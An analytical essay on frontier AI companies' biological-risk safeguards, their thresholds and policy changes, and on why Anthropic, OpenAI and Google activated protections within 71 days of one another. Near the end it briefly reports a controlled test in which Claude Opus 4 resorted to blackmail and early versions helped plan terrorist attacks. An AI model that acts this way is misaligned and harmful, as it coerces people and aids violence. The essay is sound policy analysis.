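In the summer, Google had left open whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, said that further analysis had confirmed that the model had not. Google did not publish that analysis.

By then Google had also changed its definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1. Version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, defines it as help to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The earlier version covered only low-resourced actors and referred to their ability to cause a mass casualty event. The new definition covers more attackers, but expected harm also depends on how likely an attack is to happen and succeed. If other obstacles still stop most attackers, a model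 can therefore become more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, especially on cloning problems, and about the same on the VCT. Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold in August under the old rules, but Google found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised framework. Google described that framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

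Google had evidence to consider as well as the new definition. In August its experts had judged that Deep Think offered substantial uplift over web search in some parts of an attack. They found that Gemini 3 Pro offered minimal uplift, mostly by saving time in gathering public information. Outside testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made them less effective. Google also considered preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently the one that Hong and colleagues later published in February 2026.

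These findings make the lower assessment more credible, but they don't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the new rules. Google could have separated the two by reporting whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold.

Google kept its CBRN mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro even though it had found the model below the alert threshold. This went further than in August, when it added mitigations in response to an alert. Google also explained that its general rule is to record uncertain cases as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigate accordingly. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar default since 2024.

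Google had called Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN information "accurate and occasionally actionable". In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind called the next model's information "highly accurate and actionable", but still too incomplete at critical stages to give the uplift the CCL requires. Google tested the model in its Deep Think mode, placed it below the alert threshold and again kept the mitigations in place.

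In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a Tracked Capability Level to its framework, below the existing Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model reaches the new level when it helps attackers enough to create a material risk of CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google must then apply mitigations and assess the remaining risk, but it does not need the safety case required at the CCL. Google had already been protecting models below the CCL as a precaution, and the new level gives it a formal reason to do so.

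The same revision lets Google consider how well other developers protect their models. If a rival's public model is at the same level but has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds less risk. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar provisions, but OpenAI had to announce any relaxation publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Google's provision has neither condition, so a rival's weak safeguards could become a reason for Google to use weaker ones.

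### OpenAI applied High safeguards to everyday models

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning models as High in August 2025, and a year later it did the same for two models for ordinary ChatGPT use. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and a new default model for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan. The default is apparently GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two updated models. OpenAI used the safeguards it had developed for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, which it also treated as High.

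In 2025, OpenAI did not publish what test scores would indicate High capability. The 2026 update gives an indicative threshold for each of four tests, based mostly on how experts around the 80th percentile performed.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Result for the updated models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | both above |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | both below, with Sol at 44.14% |
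| Tacit knowledge | 80% | both above when refusals count as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | both above |

Each model exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI continued to treat both as High. It did not repeat its 2025 statement that it lacked definitive evidence. Outsiders can now see roughly how the scores led to the decision, which they could not do for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

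The new thresholds leave some uncertainty because the tests are only proxies for laboratory help. Counting every refusal on the tacit-knowledge test as a correct answer avoids underestimating a cautious model but may overestimate its knowledge. Earlier models would also have passed at least one of the new thresholds. In 2025, SecureBio measured o3 at 42.0% on its virology test, well above the 31% threshold, although OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold.

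OpenAI has a clearer procedure for the next threshold, Critical. Both models scored below the indicative thresholds on two tests of biological design. OpenAI decides by majority, so it skipped a third test that could not have changed the outcome.

The safeguards trained into the models changed less than the tests. On OpenAI's set of severe biological requests, training alone kept 95.4% of the updated Sol's answers and 93.7% of Luna's within safe limits, compared with 96.1% for GPT-5.4 and 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI still depends on its monitors to catch unsafe answers that training doesn't prevent. It said it trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests, which partly answers the doubt about whether its layers of safeguards were independent.

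### Anthropic extended the safeguards and rewrote the policy behind them

Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 Standard to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. One generation later, in September, it extended the standard to Sonnet 4.5. It still distinguished between models, keeping the smaller Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 in October, but more of its range now needed the stronger protections. OpenAI's decision on Luna similarly extended stronger safeguards to smaller and more widely used models.

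Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It relies more on regular risk reports and published plans for future safeguards.

By June 2026 Anthropic had also changed its categories to CB-1 and CB-2, which do not correspond exactly to CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CBRN-3 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and CBRN-4 concerned help to state weapons programmes rather than new kinds of weapon. In September Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had done with Mythos 5.

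Strong biological safeguards therefore stayed in place after the policy that first required them had changed. The change still matters because a company can run the same classifiers while promising less. If Anthropic later found the protections too burdensome, outsiders would have a weaker commitment to hold it to.

### Trusted access became a product

In August 2025 OpenAI was still preparing a programme to give approved life scientists a less restricted model. In 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model that it offers to vetted organisations. Trusted access was now a way to sell a specialised model as well as to exempt approved users from a general model's filters.

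Giving qualified researchers a separate model lets OpenAI restrict the general one more tightly without stopping their work. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI listed trusted access among its safeguards, alongside monitoring, access controls and enforcement against accounts.

Selling restricted access gives OpenAI a commercial reason to approve customers. This can conflict with the purpose of the restrictions, because careful vetting costs money and turns some buyers away. Small laboratories and independent researchers may still find it hard to qualify.

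xAI chose a different balance. In its September 2026 account, xAI said it considered refusing legitimate biological work as serious a risk as helping someone misuse it. It described safeguards that try to distinguish harmful from ordinary requests, rather than a separate model for approved scientists.

### What public rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all address weapons that could cause mass harm, but none requires companies to adopt the same safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google activated in 2025.

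The European Code was published in July 2025, in the middle of the eleven weeks. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess CBRN risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, reduce risks to that level and report to the EU's AI Office. Developers choose their own safeguards, and the chapter lists input and output filters, refusal training and staged access as examples. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

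California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Developers must explain how they set capability thresholds, choose mitigations and protect model weights, but the law does not set the thresholds or specify a classifier, a bug bounty or a security level. Its main effect on the 2025 practice is that a company can now face penalties for breaking its own published rules.

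New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also leaves the choice of biological safeguards to developers.

These rules seem to have influenced how companies document their work. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December, the day before California's law took effect. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for CBRN Uplift Level 1 from RAND's SL2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Developers who follow the European Code must also plan for insiders and outside groups. The timing and the overlap don't prove that the rules caused these changes, since companies were revising their frameworks anyway.

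The laws therefore make it harder for a large developer to have no biological safety policy, but they allow policies to differ greatly. A developer could comply with California's law by publishing a policy with a high threshold for stronger safeguards and following it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote with the backing of many governments, groups the 2025 decisions together. It describes several developers adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. That description fits Opus 4 well but GPT-5 less well, since OpenAI's main stated reason for GPT-5's safeguards was to prepare for later models.

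### Which practices lasted

By September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tested their leading models for dangerous biological knowledge, trained them to refuse and applied further protections when customers used them. Leaving those protections on had also become normal. Google kept them on after finding its models below the alert threshold, and xAI kept them on without having declared a threshold. This is the strongest evidence of a common minimum among developers that run their own leading models.

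But the minimum is narrow. Google's April 2026 framework lists monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak repair, identity checks and bug bounties only as measures it may use. xAI described its filters and monitoring but did not publish how well the filters resist a determined attacker. Developers also still differed in how much detail they made public. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page listed one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to that report for its mitigations.

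Several practices were still unique to one company. OpenAI published numerical thresholds for High capability and moved trusted access to a separate model. Anthropic gave the most detail about its defences against theft and the prices it paid for jailbreaks. Google required a written safety case at its critical level and named the security level it recommended, but said it might accept weaker security than it recommended if other public models had similar abilities and weaker protection.

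Anthropic's pause pledge lapsed, and Google's CBRN alert did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro. The safeguards also became much less provisional. In May 2025 Anthropic had said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed it was below the threshold. Google later reached a similar conclusion about Deep Think, but kept safeguards on the models that followed.

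## Why three companies acted within weeks of one another

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each first activated stronger biological safeguards as a precaution between 22 May and 1 August 2025, a span of 71 days. Each company gave reasons for its own decision, but none explained why the others acted at nearly the same time. There are five plausible explanations, and each would leave different evidence in the record.

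| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Shared evidence | The companies saw the same worrying results and acted soon afterwards |
| Converging norms | The companies already had similar rules, and one activation made it harder for the others to do nothing |
| Competitive signalling | Prominent announcements, strong claims and cheap safeguards |
| Anticipated regulation | Decisions that follow legal deadlines and match what lawmakers want |
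| Coinciding release schedules | Each company acted on its next major model, whenever that was ready |

### How surprising the timing was

A rough calculation shows that the coincidence is not extraordinary. Suppose each company picks a date at random within a period of *T* days, without regard to the others. The probability that all three dates fall within *d* days of one another is

3(*d*/*T*)² − 2(*d*/*T*)³

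If three dates were chosen at random, the chance that they would all fall within 71 days is about 3% over a two-year period, 10% over one year and 34% over six months. The right period depends on how closely the companies' models had kept pace with one another. Because the companies were close competitors, a year or less seems more realistic than two. These figures somewhat understate the role of chance, because people noticed the cluster only after it had happened and would have found a 90-day cluster nearly as striking.

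Release schedules also explain the dates. Anthropic had decided after its February release to protect its next, most advanced model, so activation depended on when Opus 4 was ready. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, OpenAI's executives said in June that they expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High capability, but gave no timetable. Schedules do not explain why all three companies decided that a new model needed protections its predecessors had not needed.

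### What the companies shared

Much of the sharing went through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry-funded non-profit that later paid for part of the large laboratory trial. Its board has one member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum held meetings every two months where company staff and outside biosafety experts discussed threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic also used a Forum meeting to work out how a model might contribute to an attack.

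The companies had also helped pay for one of their main tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which supported SecureBio's work on the test. In a June 2025 post, *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum said the test's 322 questions were available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

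In March 2025, eight weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4, all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which include capabilities related to CBRN weapons. Under this agreement, Anthropic could have told OpenAI and Google about Opus 4's results before announcing them. The Forum has not published what its members exchanged, so outsiders do not know whether Anthropic did.

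The companies also relied on some of the same outside specialists. SecureBio advised Anthropic on threats and tested OpenAI's models, and Google used an earlier version of SecureBio's virology test. Signature Science helped develop Anthropic's long-form virology tasks and assessed ChatGPT agent. The UK AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and Google had given it earlier Gemini models to evaluate. Evaluators who have come to see a certain kind of answer as alarming will probably report it as alarming to every company they work for, even if they never share one client's results with another. The three decisions are therefore not independent evidence that models had become more dangerous.

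Even so, shared evidence does not explain the timing well. The companies had already released models without these safeguards that beat the expert average on virology tests, and each company set its own thresholds, some of them secret. The results that seem to have mattered most were also private until release. They came from Anthropic's planning trial, SecureBio's assessment of literature searches by OpenAI's agent, and Google's expert panel.

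The Frontier Model Forum did not supply a common trigger either. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief it dated ten days before Opus 4 came out, said that companies should weigh several kinds of evidence together, but that it was still unclear which combination would show that a model had reached a threshold. The shared laboratory trial could have provided stronger evidence, but its results came too late.

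None of the three companies could still be confident that the risk was low. In February 2026 Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could not make a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. OpenAI and Google were in much the same position in the summer of 2025. This explains why several companies would begin to consider precautions at around the same time, but the zone was wide enough that they could have acted months apart.

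### How similar rules made similar decisions likely

The companies' rules had a common origin. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea and pitch it to companies, as he describes in his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

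Governments then encouraged the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk and explain how they would keep risk below those thresholds. A few days before the Paris summit, Google published the version of its framework that it later applied to Deep Think.

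By May 2025 all six Forum members had thresholds for biological risk, and the Forum described an "emerging industry consensus" on the most important one. By its definition, a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum acknowledged that members had not settled what "significant" means or which baseline to use. They fully agreed only on the need to measure help to low-skilled attackers, though some also had thresholds for help to experts.

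The brief also treats thresholds in a way that favours early action. The Forum wrote that companies should use this threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards, because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon. A company can more easily act before it is certain if crossing the threshold means that it should take more care, not that disaster is likely.

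Anthropic hoped to influence OpenAI and Google, but the similarity of their rules does not mean that they copied its decision. Anthropic published its report on Opus 4 partly to contribute to an industry-wide discussion, and it has long said that it wants its policy to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. In 2026 it claimed some success, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, although Google's came eight months later, and that some companies had since introduced similar biological classifiers.

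Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, and the order of events does not prove it. METR's proposal could have led several companies to similar rules even if Anthropic had never published its own. Anthropic also admitted that one part of its plan had mostly failed. It had expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments, but its uncertainty made the case weak.

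The companies' similar language is also weak evidence of a connection between their decisions. OpenAI and Google both wrote of taking a "precautionary approach", and Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional". People used such phrases about environmental and health risks long before 2025, so companies describing the same kind of decision could easily have chosen them independently.

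OpenAI's preparations suggest that it was not simply copying Anthropic. The company said they began more than a year before it released ChatGPT agent. On 18 June, 27 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI already had early versions of its protections running on released models. It is unlikely to have built and deployed them in that time.

OpenAI spent many months building its safeguards, but it could have decided in a day that a model needed them. It had placed o3 below High capability, then treated ChatGPT agent as High, though the two scored about the same on most biology tests. Anthropic's announcement came between those two judgements. It may have had no effect, or it may have made OpenAI's reviewers more willing to treat a borderline model as High. OpenAI's long preparation shows only that its work on safeguards began before Anthropic's announcement.

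Employees seem to have begun holding other companies to shared expectations. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July, OpenAI's Boaz Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" and said it broke with "industry best practices", as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported. xAI published a model card the following month. Both men were criticising a competitor, and they objected to missing documents and test results, not missing classifiers. Still, a company that had just seen this had good reason to expect criticism if it released a borderline model without explaining its safeguards.

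A company evidently did not have to belong to the Forum to adopt similar protections. xAI had no seat on the Forum's board, yet it added biological filters that summer. It did so without a precautionary activation, which suggests that ideas about filters had spread further than the practice of activating safeguards as a precaution.

### Whether the warnings were advertising

When a company warns that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, it also signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful. Sceptics can point out that such a warning is hard to disprove, especially when the company keeps much of the evidence secret. A precautionary finding is even safer for the company, which gets the attention without having to defend a claim that its product is dangerous.

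Some of the publicity fits this account. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, TIME published *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's exclusive interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Kaplan said that someone could try to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible. This is far more vivid than anything in Anthropic's official finding. But he also said that Anthropic was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

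OpenAI's executives briefed Axios before the company had a model to classify. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said that the growing power of AI showed the importance of a US-led expansion of AI infrastructure around the world. He was using a warning about danger to support a policy that would benefit OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company needed "near perfection" in detecting harmful use. Its monitor fell well short of that in the hard test OpenAI reported a month later, though Heidecke was also counting on human reviewers to catch what the automated systems missed.

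The companies differed greatly in how prominently they announced their findings.

| Company | How it announced its finding | Who spoke publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An announcement and two reports on the day of release | Its chief scientist, in an exclusive interview |
| OpenAI | A warning in June, then sections of system cards in July and August | Executives in June, safety staff in July |
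| Google | A section of a model card | No executive prominently |

Advertising was probably not the main purpose. Google's finding was arguably the most definite of the three, since it reported that Deep Think had reached a threshold defined in advance, yet Google drew the least attention to its finding. Anthropic also could have made the same claim about Sonnet 4 but did not.

Press coverage also both helped and hurt the companies. The day after OpenAI's June warning, Nolan (2025) discussed it alongside Anthropic's activation of stronger safeguards in the Fortune article *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*. The article then described a controlled test in which Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail, and early versions that had helped to plan terrorist attacks. A company that wanted to look capable had less alarming ways to do so, such as pointing to its models' scores in programming,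 mathematics and science, which customers could already compare.

The safeguards were also more expensive than a press release. A mistaken block gives a paying customer a reason to try another company's model, and the filters use computing power that the company could otherwise sell or use for something else. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Kaplan said, "We really don't want to impact customers." Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the low end of the 5% to 10% it had anticipated in its standard, though it would have needed many of them anyway.

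Karnofsky described less visible work inside Anthropic, where staff in many departments had to fit classifiers into the company's systems, respond to complaints, decide on exemptions and get partner companies to apply the same rules. He believed Anthropic would not have achieved such resistance to jailbreaks without something like its policy, but he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

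These costs make the safeguards more than a publicity exercise, but they do not rule out a wish to look responsible. A company can sincerely believe a precaution is sensible and also expect to benefit from announcing it. By 2026 Anthropic considered the costs of its ASL-3 safeguards "reasonable", so even a modest benefit to its reputation could have outweighed them.

It is unclear whether governments rewarded companies for the warnings. In the week OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. At that point xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, and Google had not yet announced its alert.

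### The pressure to find a model safe

Companies also have a strong reason to be late in announcing that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's rules prohibit it from releasing a model with High capability until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If OpenAI finds that a model has crossed the threshold before the safeguards are ready, it has to delay the product or limit who can use it. It would avoid both if it found that the model was just below the threshold.

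Karnofsky wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that models lacked the abilities covered by the thresholds above CBRN-3, or that safeguards would be strong enough. Declaring that a model had reached one of these thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow its development, with little public benefit. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements because of this pressure.

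This suggests a sixth explanation, that companies acknowledged the danger when they had safeguards ready. Doing so earlier would have hurt their business more, because with safeguards ready a company could release the model anyway and had something to show for its investment.

The record fits this explanation fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI each worked on stronger protections while still rating their leading models below the threshold. Each classified a model as above the threshold only once those protections were ready. Google did not say when it built its protections for Deep Think, so its decision is harder to assess.

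Good planning could produce the same sequence, because a company that prepares safeguards early will have them ready when its model approaches the threshold. A clearer test would be a model that a company publicly judged to be over the threshold while its safeguards were unfinished, but that did not happen in 2025. OpenAI did delay its open-weight model that July to run more safety tests, which shows that it would sometimes postpone a release, but it then found the model to be below High capability.

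### Whether regulation was the reason

The European Union published its Code of Practice in July 2025, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, the day after Google released Deep Think. In the week it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it would sign the Code. A company planning to sign had a reason to show that it could assess and reduce biological risk.

Anthropic began preparing after February and acted in May, which is too early to fit these dates closely. The Code also let the companies choose their own safeguards, so none of them needed to declare a possible threshold crossing to comply. European rules better explain how thoroughly the companies documented their decisions than why they made them.

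Legal pressure was weakening in the United States. The Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had argued at the Paris summit for putting "pro-growth AI policies" first. If fear of US regulation had been the main motive, companies would have had less reason to act in the summer of 2025 than a year earlier.

Companies may instead have wanted to influence later laws. Karnofsky wrote that lawmakers find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow, and that one of the original aims was to test practices that could later become law. A company that adopts safeguards voluntarily can show that they are feasible and steer lawmakers towards rules it already meets. This motive fits Anthropic best, because it described influencing policy as a purpose of its framework. There is less evidence that the motive affected OpenAI's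 or Google's decisions about particular models.

### Whether the companies' rules constrained them

The explanation from norms assumes that companies take their published rules seriously. Two disputes from the spring of 2025 give reasons for doubt.

The day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused it of retreating from a promise, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In September 2023 Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy did not publicly set out what ASL-4 would require.

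Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It later added that the current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching those thresholds, and that the new policy did not include these in detail. He also found that Anthropic had left the dropped promise out of its main list of policy changes, although it appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page.

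Anthropic therefore did not break the rules in force when it released Opus 4. A commenter on Lovely's article also argued that the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 at all. This is technically correct, but accepting this defence would make the 2023 promise nearly worthless, because a company could postpone the duty indefinitely by calling each activation precautionary. Lovely's complaint about openness is stronger than his complaint about the change itself. Companies should be able to improve their rules, but the public can hold them to a promise only if it can easily see when they have withdrawn it.

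Another commenter pointed out that, shortly before the release, Anthropic had narrowed which of its own staff the ASL-3 security standard covered. Lovely agreed that this was more significant. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, and that stopping such people would have been unrealistic in the time available. He did not mention the revised footnote, but his account suggests that the stricter reading could have held up the release. In this case Anthropic seems to have adjusted the requirement to what it could achieve.

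Google's dispute was about publishing safety results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to violate promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a first version that month, which Lovely later described as light on details.

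The White House commitment called for reports on all major public releases more powerful than the leading models of the time. Under the Seoul commitments, companies also had to be open about how they evaluated safety, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. These exceptions could justify omitting some results, but they do not explain why Google published nothing for weeks. OpenAI had also been late with the system card for an earlier research product. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Fortune that companies unable to keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly.

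Four months later, Google reported the Deep Think alert in a model card published at release. Google may have been responding to the criticism, or it may have had more time to prepare. Either way, norms for biological safeguards and norms for publication did not develop together. Google had tested for biological risk all along but did not reliably publish what it found.

The companies' rules therefore had some force. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards when its policy required them. But the companies could rewrite a requirement before it took effect, as Anthropic did with a security requirement, or miss a promised publication date without a formal penalty. Karnofsky thought the main pressure on a company was the embarrassment of missing a target it had publicly associated with safety. That pressure works best when outsiders can see the target and whether the company has met it.

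### Which explanations fit together

These explanations mostly account for different parts of what happened. Similar rules allowed the companies to activate safeguards as a precaution, and they had reason to do so once their test results were no longer reassuring. Having safeguards ready made this practical, and release schedules determined the week in which each company acted. Signalling helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the press, and regulation helps explain why companies documented their actions.

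Some versions of these explanations conflict. Anthropic's example made little difference if OpenAI had planned by early 2025 to treat its next significant model as High, but it could have mattered a great deal if OpenAI's reviewers were undecided until late May. If Anthropic shared Opus 4's results privately before release, the companies may have reached similar judgements partly because they relied on the same test results.

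Outsiders would need dated internal records to settle these questions, such as the first draft in which OpenAI described a model as High, or a log of what Forum members told one another that spring. Companies are unlikely to publish all of this. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), members had already discussed which test results to publish, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private. The evidence that would best show whether the companies acted on shared information or imitated one another may well be restricted to those experts or kept private.
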